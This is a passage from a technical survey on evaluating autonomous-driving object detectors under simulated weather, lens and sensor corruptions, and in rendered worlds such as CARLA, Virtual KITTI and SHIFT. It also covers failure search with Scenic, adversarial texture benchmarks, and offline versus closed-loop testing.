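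These corruptions are the "3D" filters under which even the best detectors in *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* nearly failed. Where a corruption had a 2D counterpart, Kar and colleagues used a measure of structural similarity to match the strength of the two at each level. But they did this on images of building interiors, where nothing is very far away. The same level may be much stronger in a street that extends for hundreds of metres, so the detectors' poor results could be partly due to thicker fog.

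Lens aberrations are flaws in how a lens forms an image. A real lens spreads each point of light into a small patch, which usually grows towards the corners of the image and differs slightly between colours. A tester can simulate a particular lens by measuring these patches, replacing every pixel with the patch for its position, and adding up the overlaps. The blur filters in COCO-C omit both the change towards the corners and the difference between colours.

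Darkening a photograph simulates a lower exposure realistically only where the original was not overexposed. A sensor records any brightness above its maximum value, say 255, as that maximum. If a lamp's true brightness is 1,000 on the same scale, a quarter of the exposure would record it as 250. A program that divides the stored value by four gives 64, which makes the lamp dull grey.

A simulation has to add sensor noise last, because the noise arises after light has passed through the fog and the lens. Kar and colleagues simulate low light by darkening the image and then adding noise, part of which depends on the amount of light and part of which comes from the electronics. Using the fog equation alone multiplies the noise already in the photograph by t, so a distant car in simulated fog is faint but unnaturally clean. In real fog, full-strength noise covers the little contrast that is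 left, which makes the car harder to detect.

### Fog and snow in laser scanners

Many automated vehicles also carry LiDAR, which sends out laser pulses and calculates distances from the time they take to return. A 3D detector looks for three-dimensional boxes in the resulting point cloud. Fog weakens a pulse on the way out and again on the way back, so the transmission is t². At β = 0.02, an object at 50 metres returns 14% of its clear-air signal, and the scanner doesn't detect returns below its threshold. Droplets also reflect some of the light, which creates points where there is no object.

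*Context-aware Bayesian Fusion for Multimodal Object Detection* simulates how droplets attenuate light. The simulation draws droplet sizes from a statistical distribution, calculates how much light each droplet removes, and multiplies by the number of droplets in a given volume. *Robo3D* (2023) includes wet ground and snow among its eight LiDAR corruptions, along with faults such as missing beams and interference between scanners.

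*Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving* (Dong, Kang et al., 2023) introduced KITTI-C, the best-known benchmark of this type for 3D detection. KITTI-C applies 24 corruptions at five severities to KITTI's validation set. The corruptions cover weather, sensor faults, movement, changes to the objects, and poor alignment between camera and scanner. A car counts as found if the predicted 3D box has an IoU of at least 0.7 with the true one. The main robustness score is AP averaged over all corruptions and severities, the same calculation as mPC. Dong and colleagues also report the relative loss of AP, which equals 1 − rPC.

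Dong and colleagues tested 24 detectors on KITTI-C and two related benchmarks. Motion-related corruptions, such as errors in correcting the point cloud for the car's own motion, reduced performance the most. Camera-only detectors were extremely vulnerable to image corruptions, while detectors that combined cameras and LiDAR were more robust. However, the averages for different sensor types are not directly comparable, because LiDAR-only detectors were not tested on camera corruptions.

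Dong and colleagues' benchmark also simulates rain, snow and fog physically for LiDAR but uses ordinary image filters for the camera. "Fog at level 3" may therefore mean different visibilities for the two sensors, which could make a detector that combines them seem to rely on the wrong one. *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026) describes a program, Clear2Fog, that generates matching fog for both. KITTI-C is still used, for example in *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* (2026).

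### Checks in weather chambers

A fog chamber is a hall or tunnel where operators can produce fog of a measured density, so testers can compare simulated fog directly with real fog. The tester records a scene in clear air and again at a visibility of, say, 50 metres, then adds simulated fog with β = 0.06 to the clear recording. If the model is accurate, a detector should find and miss the same objects in both foggy versions.

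Few researchers seem to have used fog-chamber recordings to check whether simulated fog causes the same detection errors as real fog, although suitable recordings exist. Besides about 12,000 samples from roads in northern Europe, the DENSE dataset, also called *Seeing Through Fog*, has 1,500 from a fog chamber, with 3D boxes. *Diffusion-Based Restoration for Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Adverse Weather* (2025) lists DENSE among its datasets, but it is about repairing degraded sensor data. Dong and colleagues report that detectors performed consistently in their synthetic weather and in real bad weather, but researchers cannot hold the scene constant on the road as they can in a chamber.

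Chambers also have limits. Tremblay and colleagues note that one set of chamber recordings with detailed distance measurements covers only four scenes. A short chamber can't reproduce a truck emerging from fog 150 metres ahead.

### Traffic and combined conditions

A physical model, like a filter, leaves the photographed scene as it was in good weather. Drivers in real fog slow down and switch on their lights, which makes a car easier to see. In rain, pedestrians carry umbrellas that hide their heads and shoulders, and trucks throw up spray. Altered photographs include none of these changes, so a detector's score on them can be too low or too high. The ground truth has the same bias, since it includes cyclists who would not have been out in bad weather.

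KITTI-C also applies its corruptions separately, although Dong and colleagues acknowledge that a vehicle may meet bad weather and an unusual object at once. The rain experiments on nuScenes suggest that adding up separate results is an unreliable way to estimate a combined effect. As rainfall increased, YOLOv2's AP fell faster on images that the translation network had already made look wet than on the originals. Tremblay and colleagues suspect that wetness and streaks reinforce each other, although blur from the network may have contributed.

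## Tests in computer-rendered worlds

In a rendered world, unlike in an altered photograph, the tester can change the traffic along with the weather.

### How a game engine makes images, boxes and masks

Most of this work uses CARLA, a free driving simulator that Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues introduced in *CARLA* (2017). It comes with digital models of streets, buildings and vehicles. Armory's attack scenes and the 2026 dataset FogDrive come from CARLA, and *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses six of its town maps. A CARLA server calculates the physics and draws the images, while the tester's own Python program places the road users and sets the weather (*CARJAN*, 2025). Version 0.9.15 runs on the game engine Unreal Engine 4.

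A game engine produces a labelled frame roughly as follows:

1. The tester's program sets the sun, clouds, rain and fog, and the engine moves every road user forward by one time step.
2. The engine projects all surfaces, stored as meshes of small triangles, onto the image of a virtual camera and keeps the nearest surface at each pixel.
3. It computes each pixel's colour from the surface material, the lights and the shadows, then adds effects such as fog and falling rain.
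4. It draws the scene again without any lighting, giving each object one flat colour. All pixels of that colour form the object's mask.

The engine also knows where each object is in three dimensions. A point X metres to the right of the camera, Y metres below it and Z metres in front of it appears at

u = f·X/Z + u₀, v = f·Y/Z + v₀,

where f is the focal length in pixels and (u₀, v₀) is the centre of the image. To get a box, the program projects the eight corners of a block around the object and draws the smallest upright rectangle that contains them. This box covers the whole object even if a van hides half of it. The alternative is to draw the rectangle around the mask, which covers only the visible part. The tester should use whichever method matches the detector's training labels.

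### Cloned streets in Virtual KITTI

To isolate the effect of one factor, the tester saves the positions of the camera and all objects in every frame, then renders the same frames with one setting changed. Replaying saved positions avoids the small differences that can arise when a simulator reruns the traffic.

Gaidon, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Virtual Worlds as Proxy for Multi-Object Tracking Analysis*, used this method to build Virtual KITTI. They rebuilt five real KITTI videos in the game engine Unity, taking the positions of the camera and each labelled car from KITTI's records. They placed trees, buildings and side roads by hand, and adjusted the sun until brightness and shadows resembled the original. Each world took about one person-day. They then rendered each world again with the camera turned 15 degrees to either side, in morning and evening light, under clouds, in fog and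 in rain. The paper describes 35 videos, while Naver Labs Europe's *Virtual KITTI dataset* page lists 50 in the released version, with 21,260 frames.

The test used Fast R-CNN, a predecessor of Faster R-CNN, which Gaidon and colleagues had trained on real images to find cars. Two trackers, DP-MCF and MDP, linked its detections over time. The main score was multi-object tracking accuracy:

MOTA = 1 − (misses + false alarms + identity switches) / ground-truth objects,

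with all counts summed over the frames of a video.

| Average over five videos | DP-MCF, real | DP-MCF, clone | MDP, real | MDP, clone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOTA | 81.7% | 82.2% | 85.9% | 86.0% |
| Mean IoU of matched boxes | 85.7% | 78.9% | 84.8% | 80.5% |
| Precision | 96.2% | 98.2% | 96.7% | 99.1% |
| Recall | 88.1% | 86.7% | 90.3% | 87.9% |

The close agreement in MOTA is weaker evidence than it looks because, for each pair of videos, Gaidon and colleagues searched for tracker settings that gave a high MOTA on both and a small difference between them. They also set the limits for ignoring hidden cars separately for each video, to match the original labels as closely as possible. *Virtual KITTI 2* (2020), which repeats the comparison with newer rendering, more cautiously states that settings exist for every pair that make the scores high and similar. Settings chosen on real video alone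 might produce a larger gap between the scores.

The box fit, which was not the main target of this search, differed by 4 to 7 points. Gaidon and colleagues attribute this to inconsistent hand-drawn labels in the real videos, especially for partly hidden cars. But training on the five clones gave worse results on seven other real videos than training on the five originals. DP-MCF reached a MOTA of 64.3% with the clones and 71.9% with the originals, while MDP reached 63.7% and 78.1%. The clones show the same traffic on the same roads, so differences in appearance and labelling probably explain much of the gap.

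With the clones as a baseline, Gaidon and colleagues measured what each change did to the trackers.

| Change to the clone | MOTA, DP-MCF | MOTA, MDP | Recall, DP-MCF | Recall, MDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera 15° right | −2.9 | −5.9 | −3.9 | −5.4 |
| Camera 15° left | −8.1 | −4.5 | −3.7 | −4.0 |
| Morning | −2.8 | −5.1 | −3.9 | −4.9 |
| Sunset | −6.8 | −6.3 | −6.1 | −5.5 |
| Overcast | −2.0 | −4.0 | −2.7 | −3.6 |
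| Rain | −7.8 | −12.0 | −8.6 | −10.9 |
| Fog | −45.2 | −57.4 | −43.3 | −53.9 |

Fog was by far the worst condition and reversed the ranking of the trackers. MDP led by about 4 points in clear air but trailed by about 8 in fog. Precision hardly changed, so nearly all of the loss came from missed cars. DP-MCF's identity switches fell from 21 per video to 4, probably because it followed so few cars in fog.

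These effects partly depend on the graphics. The rain was a simple particle effect without drops on the lens, so the measured effect of rain may be too small. In *Virtual KITTI 2*, changes in lighting affected tracking less than in the original rendering, although the scenes were the same. The Dutch research organisation TNO later used that version for its own comparison of simulation and reality.

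### Why factors must also vary together

Separate tests of fog and darkness do not show what fog does at night. The extra effect of the combination is the interaction:

interaction = S(fog, night) − S(fog, day) − S(clear, night) + S(clear, day),

where S is the detector's score. Suppose a detector scores 50 on a clear day, 40 in fog by day and 35 on a clear night. If the two losses simply added up, it would score 25 in fog at night. If it actually scores 10, the interaction is −15, and neither of the separate tests could have revealed it.

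The same formula requires equal fog by day and at night, which testers do not always ensure. Published results for four traffic scenes in CARLA, each under up to 18 conditions, show the difficulty. In a scene with a crash at a roundabout, detectors with different training data had the following AP scores:

| Condition | Trained on BDD100K | Trained on COCO | Trained on CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny | 76.0 | 70.0 | 66.9 |
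| Partial darkness | 77.4 | 73.5 | 32.2 |
| Fog, four versions | 45.7 to 79.9 | 29.6 to 74.1 | 23.1 to 62.9 |
| Fog and partial darkness | 47.1 | 46.2 | 9.0 |

The detector trained on CARLA images did worse in darkness and fog combined than in darkness or any of the fogs alone. Darkness alone did not harm the detector trained on BDD100K, and its score in the combined condition was within the range of its scores in fog. Whether the two factors interacted depends on which fog the combined condition contained. If the fog was mild, adding darkness lowered the BDD100K detector's score by almost 30 points, whereas if it was thick, darkness caused no further loss.

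Scores also varied more between scenes than between weather conditions. In sunshine, the BDD100K detector scored 76.0 at the roundabout, 24.4 on a group of runners and 13.0 on a crash ahead. Across all 18 conditions, its score on the crash was lowest in sunshine and highest, at 36.6, in fog and rain. Rain and fog are unlikely to have made the cars easier to find, so something else, such as the position of the traffic, probably changed between runs.

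*Adver-City* (2024), a dataset of 110 CARLA scenarios for vehicles that share sensor data, includes clear weather, fog, heavy rain, and fog and heavy rain together. With these four conditions, a tester can calculate how much the combined effect of fog and rain on a detector differs from the sum of their separate effects, provided that each is as strong in the combination as it is alone.

### SHIFT

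The number of possible scenes grows quickly as more conditions vary. In *SHIFT*, Sun, Segu and colleagues (2022) defined six times of day, nine types of weather, and three levels each for the number of vehicles and of pedestrians. Changing one factor at a time from a standard scene would take 18 combinations, while covering every combination would take 486. They chose a setting for each factor uniformly at random and recorded the scenes in CARLA at eight locations.

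This produced 4,250 sequences of 50 seconds each, about nine per combination. In another 600 sequences, conditions change during the drive, for example from day to night and back, over 20 seconds, 200 seconds or 33 minutes. The two sets add up to 4,850 sequences, the total given in the conference version by Sun and colleagues, although one passage in the preprint gives 5,250.

SHIFT starts each sequence from a random state, whereas Virtual KITTI replays the same traffic in each kind of weather. Comparing a detector's results in rain and clear weather on SHIFT therefore means comparing averages over different scenes. With hundreds of sequences in each condition, the differences in traffic should largely cancel out.

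Sun and colleagues trained models for several tasks only on clear daytime images, then tested them in other conditions. The percentages are the share of the clear daytime score that each model kept.

| Task, model and score | Clear day | Overcast | Rain | Fog | Dawn or dusk | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection, Faster R-CNN, AP | 46.9 | 41.1 (88%) | 41.3 (88%) | 21.0 (45%) | 37.3 (80%) | 15.4 (33%) |
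| Instance segmentation, Mask R-CNN, AP | 39.3 | 34.0 (87%) | 35.0 (89%) | 18.7 (48%) | 30.7 (78%) | 13.1 (33%) |
| Semantic segmentation, DRN-D, mIoU | 83.6 | 79.4 (95%) | 54.6 (65%) | 62.4 (75%) | 60.8 (73%) | 42.8 (51%) |
| Tracking, QDTrack, MOTA | 56.2 | 46.2 (82%) | 41.9 (75%) | 25.0 (44%) | 44.7 (80%) | 16.5 (29%) |

Night was the worst condition for every task. The dataset contains fog at night, but these results vary only one condition at a time. The weather columns cover only daytime, and the last two columns cover only clear weather.

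Semantic segmentation kept more of its score than detection did at night and in fog, but much less in rain. Rain in SHIFT includes heavy cloud, puddles and a little fog as well as falling drops. The detector scored about the same in rain as under an overcast sky, so the clouds alone could account for its loss. The segmentation model's score barely dropped under clouds but fell 29 points in rain.

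Sun and colleagues trace part of that loss to the sky. In rain, the IoU for sky fell by 69% and the model labelled a quarter of sky pixels as building, compared with 2% in fog. A detector has no sky class, so it cannot make this mistake. But sky is only one of SHIFT's 23 classes, so its 69% drop lowers mIoU by at most 3 points. Most of the loss must therefore come from other classes, including building, to which the model wrongly assigns sky pixels. Reflections in puddles may also cause the model to mislabel the road.

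Most detection errors in bad weather were missed objects, because confidence scores fell below the threshold. Sun and colleagues report that AP for cars fell by 74% in fog and 40% in rain. The 40% figure is hard to reconcile with a loss of only 12% over all classes, and may come from a different detector or setting.

The sequences with gradual changes can show whether a model that adapts to new conditions still performs well when the old ones return, which separate clear and dark recordings cannot. Sun and colleagues let a segmentation model adjust itself to each new frame, without labels, as day turned to night and back. The model improved in the dark but did not recover its original daytime score when daylight returned. In another experiment, adapting the model to a new condition in small steps raised mIoU in rain from 54.6 to 64.9 but lowered it in fog from 62.4 to 57.3.

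### SHIFT and real streets in BDD100K

Sun and colleagues repeated the test on BDD100K to find out whether such results hold outside CARLA. They trained three detectors (YOLOv3, Faster R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN) and three segmentation models (FCN, DRN-D and DeepLabv3+) on clear daytime images from each dataset, then tested each model on the other conditions in the same dataset. They conclude that the ranking of the models and their relative performance losses are compatible between the two datasets.

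Their figures for DRN-D show how loosely the losses agree. They also include VIPER, a dataset recorded from a commercial video game.

| Dataset | Day, mIoU | Rain | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDD100K (real) | 47.9 | 37.6 (78%) | 20.6 (43%) |
| SHIFT | 83.6 | 54.6 (65%) | 42.8 (51%) |
| VIPER | 59.3 | 53.0 (89%) | 55.1 (93%) |

Performance drops more at night than in rain in both SHIFT and BDD100K. In VIPER, it drops more in rain, but both drops are very small. SHIFT shows a larger drop in rain than real streets do, and a smaller one at night. For detection, however, SHIFT's drop at night seems too large. When Michaelis and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN on BDD100K's daytime images, it kept 72% of its AP at night, compared with 33% in SHIFT. Their training images and classes differed from those in SHIFT, which could explain some of this gap, though probably not all.

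The agreement was weakest for calibration. Sun and colleagues compared three ways of estimating a segmentation model's confidence: using the model's own class probabilities, running the model several times with random parts switched off (Monte Carlo dropout), and combining several separately trained models (an ensemble). The table gives the calibration error in per cent, where lower is better.

| Dataset and method | Clear | Partly cloudy | Overcast | Fog | Rain | Dawn or dusk | Night |
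|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHIFT, class probabilities | 3.3 | 32.6 | 14.2 | 48.8 | 64.3 | 43.7 | 64.7 |
| SHIFT, dropout | 1.2 | 13.1 | 7.6 | 20.8 | 10.0 | 27.2 | 39.6 |
| SHIFT, ensemble | 1.4 | 12.3 | 7.5 | 23.4 | 8.9 | 18.7 | 36.9 |
| BDD100K, class probabilities | 9.6 | 23.2 | 9.9 | 9.7 | 7.7 | 10.6 | 48.6 |
| BDD100K, dropout | 12.3 | 22.0 | 7.8 | 13.0 | 11.4 | 13.1 | 41.4 |
| BDD100K, ensemble | 12.6 | 18.8 | 9.2 | 11.7 | 11.8 | 13.9 | 39.8 |

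Sun and colleagues say that the methods rank in the same order in both datasets. This is true of the average over the six changed conditions, but on BDD100K those averages differ by at most one percentage point. In individual conditions the order often differs. Class probabilities are the worst method in every condition in SHIFT, yet on BDD100K they are the best in clear weather, fog, rain and at dawn or dusk. For class probabilities, rain is nearly as bad as night in SHIFT but is the best condition on BDD100K. A developer who relied on SHIFT would replace them with an ensemble to improve calibration in rain, but this would make calibration slightly worse on real rainy streets.

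Some of the disagreement may come from BDD100K's loose "rainy" label. Both datasets do agree that confidence is least reliable at night.

### Limits of rendered worlds

A simulator has a limited stock of cars, people and buildings, and rendering more frames does not add to it. When Sun and colleagues increased the number of training sequences from 1,500 to 3,000, their segmentation score stayed at about 63, and their detection score improved more slowly than before, from 46.8 to 50.1. They suggest that the simulator's limited variety is the cause. Simulated test sets are limited in the same way, so a detector that recognises every car model in CARLA may still miss a real car towing a trailer full of branches.

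Rendered streets also tend to have fewer posters, shop displays and piles of rubbish that a detector might mistake for a person, so a test can underestimate false alarms. In Virtual KITTI, precision was higher on the clones than on the real videos for both trackers. Less cluttered surroundings could explain this, but so could the more consistent labels.

The labels may include objects that nobody could see. To deal with hidden cars, Gaidon and colleagues divided the number of pixels in each car's mask by the area of its box, and ignored cars with too low a share. They also calculated how visible each car was in fog, but describe thresholds only for cars that are small, hidden by other objects or cut off by the image edge, so some of the cars missed in fog may have been invisible. SHIFT marks objects that are hidden or cut off, but not cars lost in fog or darkness. It also has many tiny objects,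 with 41% of its boxes measuring less than 15 pixels (the square root of width times height), compared with 31% in BDD100K. The back of an ordinary car falls below that size at about 70 metres from SHIFT's cameras.

Weather settings often have no physical meaning. SHIFT gives fog and rain as percentages of the strongest effect CARLA allows, so a tester cannot tell how many metres of visibility remain in "90% fog". *Measuring the Effects of Environmental Influences* (2024), which tests detectors in a Unity simulation, notes that studies are hard to compare because existing datasets lack labelled weather intensities. Newer datasets have begun to add these labels. *SCOPE* (2024), for instance, simulates weather of known intensity for camera and LiDAR in its 17,600 frames.

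Missing details can also make a condition too hard. Cars in the standard version of CARLA 0.9.6 had no working lamps, so night tests lacked the lights that make real cars easy to spot in the dark. THI, a technical university in Ingolstadt, added working lamps for its own dataset.

Finally, a model can overfit to the simulator that tests it. SHIFT's models were trained on CARLA images and then tested with the same engine, towns and vehicles. DRN-D scored 83.6 on SHIFT's clear days and 47.9 on BDD100K's, which suggests that the rendered streets are much easier, although the class lists may also differ. If a model has partly overfitted to how CARLA renders a car in sunshine, its clear-weather score will be too high, and its loss in fog or darkness will look larger than it would for a model trained on real images. But training on CARLA images does not guarantee a high score in CARLA. At the CARLA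 roundabout, the detector trained on CARLA images did worse in sunshine than those trained on BDD100K and COCO, and far worse in partial darkness.

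## Searching a simulator for failures

SHIFT and Virtual KITTI show how a detector performs on average in conditions that the testers chose in advance. A tester can also have a program search for conditions in which the detector fails. The program uses the result of each test to choose the next, so that it finds as many difficult scenes as possible. A tester who wants to estimate average performance must instead draw scenes at random, without favouring difficult ones.

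### The search loop

The tester first lists the parameters that may vary and the allowed range of each, such as a pedestrian's distance from the camera, the height of the sun and the density of the fog. The program then repeats five steps:

1. It picks a value for each parameter.
2. The simulator renders the scene and outputs the ground truth.
3. The detector processes the image.
4. The program calculates a failure score, which measures how close the detector came to failing.
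5. It uses the scores so far to pick new values.

A score that only records whether the detector found the pedestrian gives the program little guidance, because all successes get the same score. The confidence of the best matching box is more useful. Suppose the confidence threshold is 0.5 and the pedestrian's box scores 0.92 in clear air and 0.71 in light fog. The detector finds the pedestrian both times, but the drop suggests that the program should try denser fog.

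The cross-entropy method is one way to pick new simulation parameters. The program runs a batch of random tests, keeps those where the detector scores worst, fits a probability distribution to their parameters and draws the next batch from it. After several rounds, most tests come from regions of the parameter space where the detector fails.

A more elaborate search is not always better. *Reinforcement learning for online testing of autonomous driving systems* (2024) replicated a study of a search method in which a learning program chooses each test. The original study reported that this method beat its alternatives, but in the replication it did no better than random tests. A revised version did beat random tests. Testers should therefore compare a search method with random tests before crediting it with the failures it finds.

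### Scenic

Purely random parameters often give useless scenes. If a program places 12 cars anywhere in any direction, some will face sideways and others will overlap. *Scenic* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) describes a programming language for defining which scenes are possible and how likely each is. By default, a car in Scenic appears at a random point on the road and faces the direction of traffic. The tester can add conditions, such as that a second car is 4 to 10 metres behind the first and far enough to one side to be partly visible. Scenic then draws random scenes and discards those that break a condition.

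Fremont and colleagues used the video game Grand Theft Auto V to render scenes for SqueezeDet, an object detector for driving. They trained it on 4,000 images from a general program, each showing one to four cars at a random time of day and in random weather. They then tested it on new images from that program and from two narrower ones.

| Test images | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Any time and weather | 83.1% | 92.6% |
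| Sunny, noon | 85.7% | 94.3% |
| Rain, midnight | 72.8% | 92.8% |

SqueezeDet's precision was 13 points lower on rainy nights than at sunny noon, but its recall was only 1.5 points lower. It found almost as many of the cars but output more false alarms. In SHIFT, by contrast, bad weather mainly caused misses, perhaps because those detectors had trained only on clear daytime images.

The language also helps to find the cause of a failure. In one image, SqueezeDet drew three boxes on a single car seen from behind at a slight angle. Fremont and colleagues wrote nine programs that each kept part of this scene and varied the rest, and generated 150 images from each. These are some of the results:

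| What varied | Precision |
|---|---|
| Background only | 50.5% |
| Car model and colour | 80.3% |
| Car's position, at any distance, seen from the same angle | 58.9% |
| Car's position and angle, at any distance | 67.5% |
| Car's position, close to the camera, seen from the same angle | 52.4% |

Precision in the original image was 33.3%, since only one of the three predicted boxes was correct. A change that raises precision a lot probably removes something that contributed to the error. The background had the least effect, while the car's model, angle and closeness to the camera all contributed. Among cars close to the camera, the car's model made little difference.

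Fremont and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training images with new images of close cars. Precision on the general test rose from 82.9% to 87.4%, while recall fell from 92.7% to 91.6%. When they instead used cropped, mirrored and blurred copies of the failed image, precision fell to 78.7%. The failure was useful for training only after they had identified the kind of scene it belonged to. *A Programmatic and Semantic Approach to Explaining and Debugging* (2019) extends this work by adding rules to Scenic programs to make a detector more likely to fail or to succeed.

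Training on a known difficulty also helped SqueezeDet detect cars that partly hide each other. Its precision on such images was 62.8% after training on 5,000 frames recorded while the game's own drivers moved around. Replacing 250 of those frames with scenes of overlapping cars raised the precision to 68.9%, averaged over eight training runs, and left results on ordinary frames unchanged.

Scenic can also describe how road users move. In one experiment in CARLA, a simulated car turns right at a junction while another car runs a red light. The two cars must always stay more than 5 metres apart, so the failure score for a run is

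ρ = smallest distance between the cars − 5 metres.

A negative score is a violation. The program varied the junction, the other car's speed and how far apart the cars were when the light changed. Out of 2,000 runs on each of two maps, 21% were violations on one map and 17% on the other. Junctions with four-lane roads and a turning radius of about 6.5 metres caused the most violations, often because both cars moved into the same lane at once. The simulated car had no cameras or detector, so these failures concern only its driving decisions.

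### Existence and frequency

A failure found by search shows that the system fails in at least one simulated scene, but not how often such scenes occur on the road. In the CARLA experiment, another driver ran a red light in every test, and the testers chose the range of speeds, so the 21% is the violation rate for these tests only. A better search would have found a higher rate with the same car.

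To estimate a frequency, the tester needs the exposure, meaning how often each condition occurs in real driving. If a condition x has probability p(x) on the road and q(x) in the test, then

estimated failure rate = (1/N) Σ f(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ),

where N is the number of tests and f is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The fraction p/q reduces the weight of conditions that the search tested too often.

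Suppose half of all tests take place in fog at night, which makes up 1% of real driving. The detector fails in 30% of these tests and in 2% of the others. It therefore fails in 16% of all tests, but its estimated failure rate on the road is 0.01 × 30% + 0.99 × 2%, or about 2.3%. Foggy nights account for most of the failures in the tests but only a small share of those expected on the road.

The calculation requires the tester to know q and the search to give every relevant condition some chance of being tested. The cross-entropy method can meet both requirements because it draws each batch from a known distribution, but many other searches cannot. The exposure p is usually harder to find than q. Weather services record fog, but there are few records of how often a child steps out between two vans at dusk. Fremont and colleagues took the frequency of car colours from real statistics but made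 the game's 13 car models equally likely, so even their random test images only partly match real traffic.

Random tests can put an upper limit on the failure rate. If 2,000 independent random tests produce no failure, the failure rate is below about 0.15% with 95% confidence, for scenes drawn from the same distribution. A search that finds no failures gives no such limit, because it may have missed the scenes in which the detector fails.

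A search can also find failures caused by flaws in the simulator, such as badly rendered shadows or a car with missing parts. The tester should look at the images before attributing a failure to the detector, and recreate the most important failures with real cameras where possible.

### Hostile textures in simulated scenes

Some adversarial attacks use a surface pattern, usually on a car, a sign or a person's clothing, to make a detector fail. In simulation, researchers can test every pattern under the same light and from the same camera positions, which is very hard to do outdoors. An earlier tool, CARLA-GeAR, uses the CARLA simulator to generate datasets for testing how well vision models withstand such attacks.

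In *PADetBench*, Lian, Pan and colleagues (2024) compared 23 published attacks and 48 detectors in more than 8,000 evaluations. They put each attack's pattern on objects in CARLA and recorded 7,200 images per attack, covering ten weather conditions and many camera positions. For comparison, they rendered the same scenes with normal surfaces and with random noise on the objects.

The attacks lowered detectors' average recall by up to 50% for vehicles and by less than 20% for people. Lian and colleagues suggest that the attacks affected vehicles more because most patterns for people are flat patches that work only from certain angles, while many vehicle patterns account for the object's three-dimensional shape. The strongest vehicle attacks removed more than 70% of a detector's recall, while others removed less than 20%. YOLO detectors were among the most resistant, and a high score on ordinary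 images did not reliably predict resistance. The attacks were less effective than their original papers had reported. Recall measures only misses, so it would hardly change under an attack that mainly adds false alarms, as the patch in Armory's CARLA scenes did.

Many earlier tests pasted the attack pattern onto the finished image, where it did not respond to light or shadow. In *ALLUDE*, Phute, Greenhalgh and colleagues (2026) render it as part of the scene instead. Their system offers 5,400 combinations of ten objects (each in its own scene), nine weather and light conditions, five camera paths, four attack algorithms and three detectors. They tested 100 combinations, chosen so that each setting appeared about equally often, and excluded 14 in which the detector missed the object even without an attack. In 40 of the remaining 86, the attack lowered average precision (AP) for the object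 below 0.5.

Phute and colleagues compared the factors by fitting a statistical model that predicts whether an attack succeeds, then measuring how much worse the model fitted without each factor.

| Factor | Loss of fit when removed | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Target object | 22% | Yes |
| Camera path | 10% | Yes |
| Weather and light | 4% | No |
| Attack algorithm | 2% | No |
| Detector | under 1% | No |

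All eight attacks on traffic lights succeeded, compared with one of ten on pedestrians and none of ten on fire hydrants. Attacks succeeded 78% of the time with a fixed, raised camera and 20% of the time with a camera flying over the object. Each object had at most ten tests, and the simulator applies textures differently to different objects, which may explain part of the difference in their results.

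Weather may still be important despite its small measured effect. Phute and colleagues caution that their design does not isolate it. They optimised each pattern for the same weather in which they tested it, but a pattern already painted on a car cannot be changed to suit the weather. They also excluded the 14 undetected objects, which removed cases in which the weather alone may have hidden the object.

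In a second experiment, which had different results, Phute and colleagues put fixed patterns on one car and measured the AP of DETR, a transformer-based detector from 2020, as conditions changed.

| Pattern | Clear noon | Dusk | Night | Heavy rain | Heavy fog | Flyover at clear noon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal paint | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Random pattern | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.64 |
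| CAMOU, a published attack | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| ALLUDE's own attack | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.78 |

With the random pattern and CAMOU, whether DETR detected the car depended on the weather and light. The random pattern hid the car at night as completely as the attacks did, even though it was not optimised to deceive a detector. A night test without this comparison would have overstated CAMOU's effect. ALLUDE's pattern worked in all weather from a fixed viewpoint but did no better than the random pattern when the camera flew over or circled the car.

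### When a miss causes a collision

In all of these detector tests, the images stay the same whatever the detector outputs. In a closed-loop test, the driving software acts on the detector's output, so the tester can count collisions as well as missed objects.

Missing a pedestrian for the same number of frames can be harmless in one scene and cause a collision in another. Suppose a car travels at 50 km/h, reacts half a second after detecting a pedestrian and brakes at 7 metres per second squared. It needs about 21 metres to stop after detection. A pedestrian steps into its path and the detector misses them for one second, during which the car covers 14 metres. If the pedestrian was 60 metres away, 46 metres remain and the car stops in time. If the pedestrian was 30 metres away, 16 metres remain and the car hits them at about 29 km/h.

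Other parts of the system can also prevent a collision, for example a tracker that remembers the pedestrian or a radar that detects them independently. An offline score such as AP does not account for these parts. Weighting objects by distance or danger makes the score reflect the outcome more closely, but it cannot reproduce how the car responds.

### Offline scores against closed-loop outcomes

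The best-known comparisons of the two kinds of test use networks that turn a camera image directly into a steering angle. In *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021) ran three such networks through 90 simulated scenarios. A network passed the offline test if its average steering error was below 2.5 degrees, and the closed-loop test if the car stayed within about a metre of the lane's centre. They chose 2.5 degrees to match the one-metre limit, because a car that steers wrong by this angle at 30 km/h drifts a metre sideways in 2.7 seconds.

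| Network | Passed both | Failed both | Failed only in closed loop | Failed only offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 13 | 36 | 40 | 1 |
| Chauffeur | 18 | 15 | 57 | 0 |
| Komanda | 13 | 23 | 53 | 1 |

The tests disagreed in 46% to 63% of the scenarios, and in all but two of these the offline test gave the more favourable result. Ul Haq and colleagues attribute this to small errors adding up. In one scenario, the steering error was below 1 degree in every image, yet the car drifted more than 1.5 metres from the centre of the lane. Errors cannot build up in the offline test because each image shows the car where a perfect driver would have put it.

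Closed-loop tests are slow, with a single scenario taking up to half an hour. Ul Haq and colleagues therefore looked for conditions, such as straight roads or rain, in which the faster offline test would be enough. None of their rules predicted agreement between the two kinds of test with more than 71% accuracy.

In *Model vs system level testing of autonomous driving systems*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2023) repeated the first version of this study, which had two networks and 50 scenarios, and reached a different conclusion. They objected mainly that averaging the steering error over a whole drive can hide a large error just before the car leaves its lane, and that the correct steering angles came from an autopilot that had followed a different path, so the angles did not match the images the network received.

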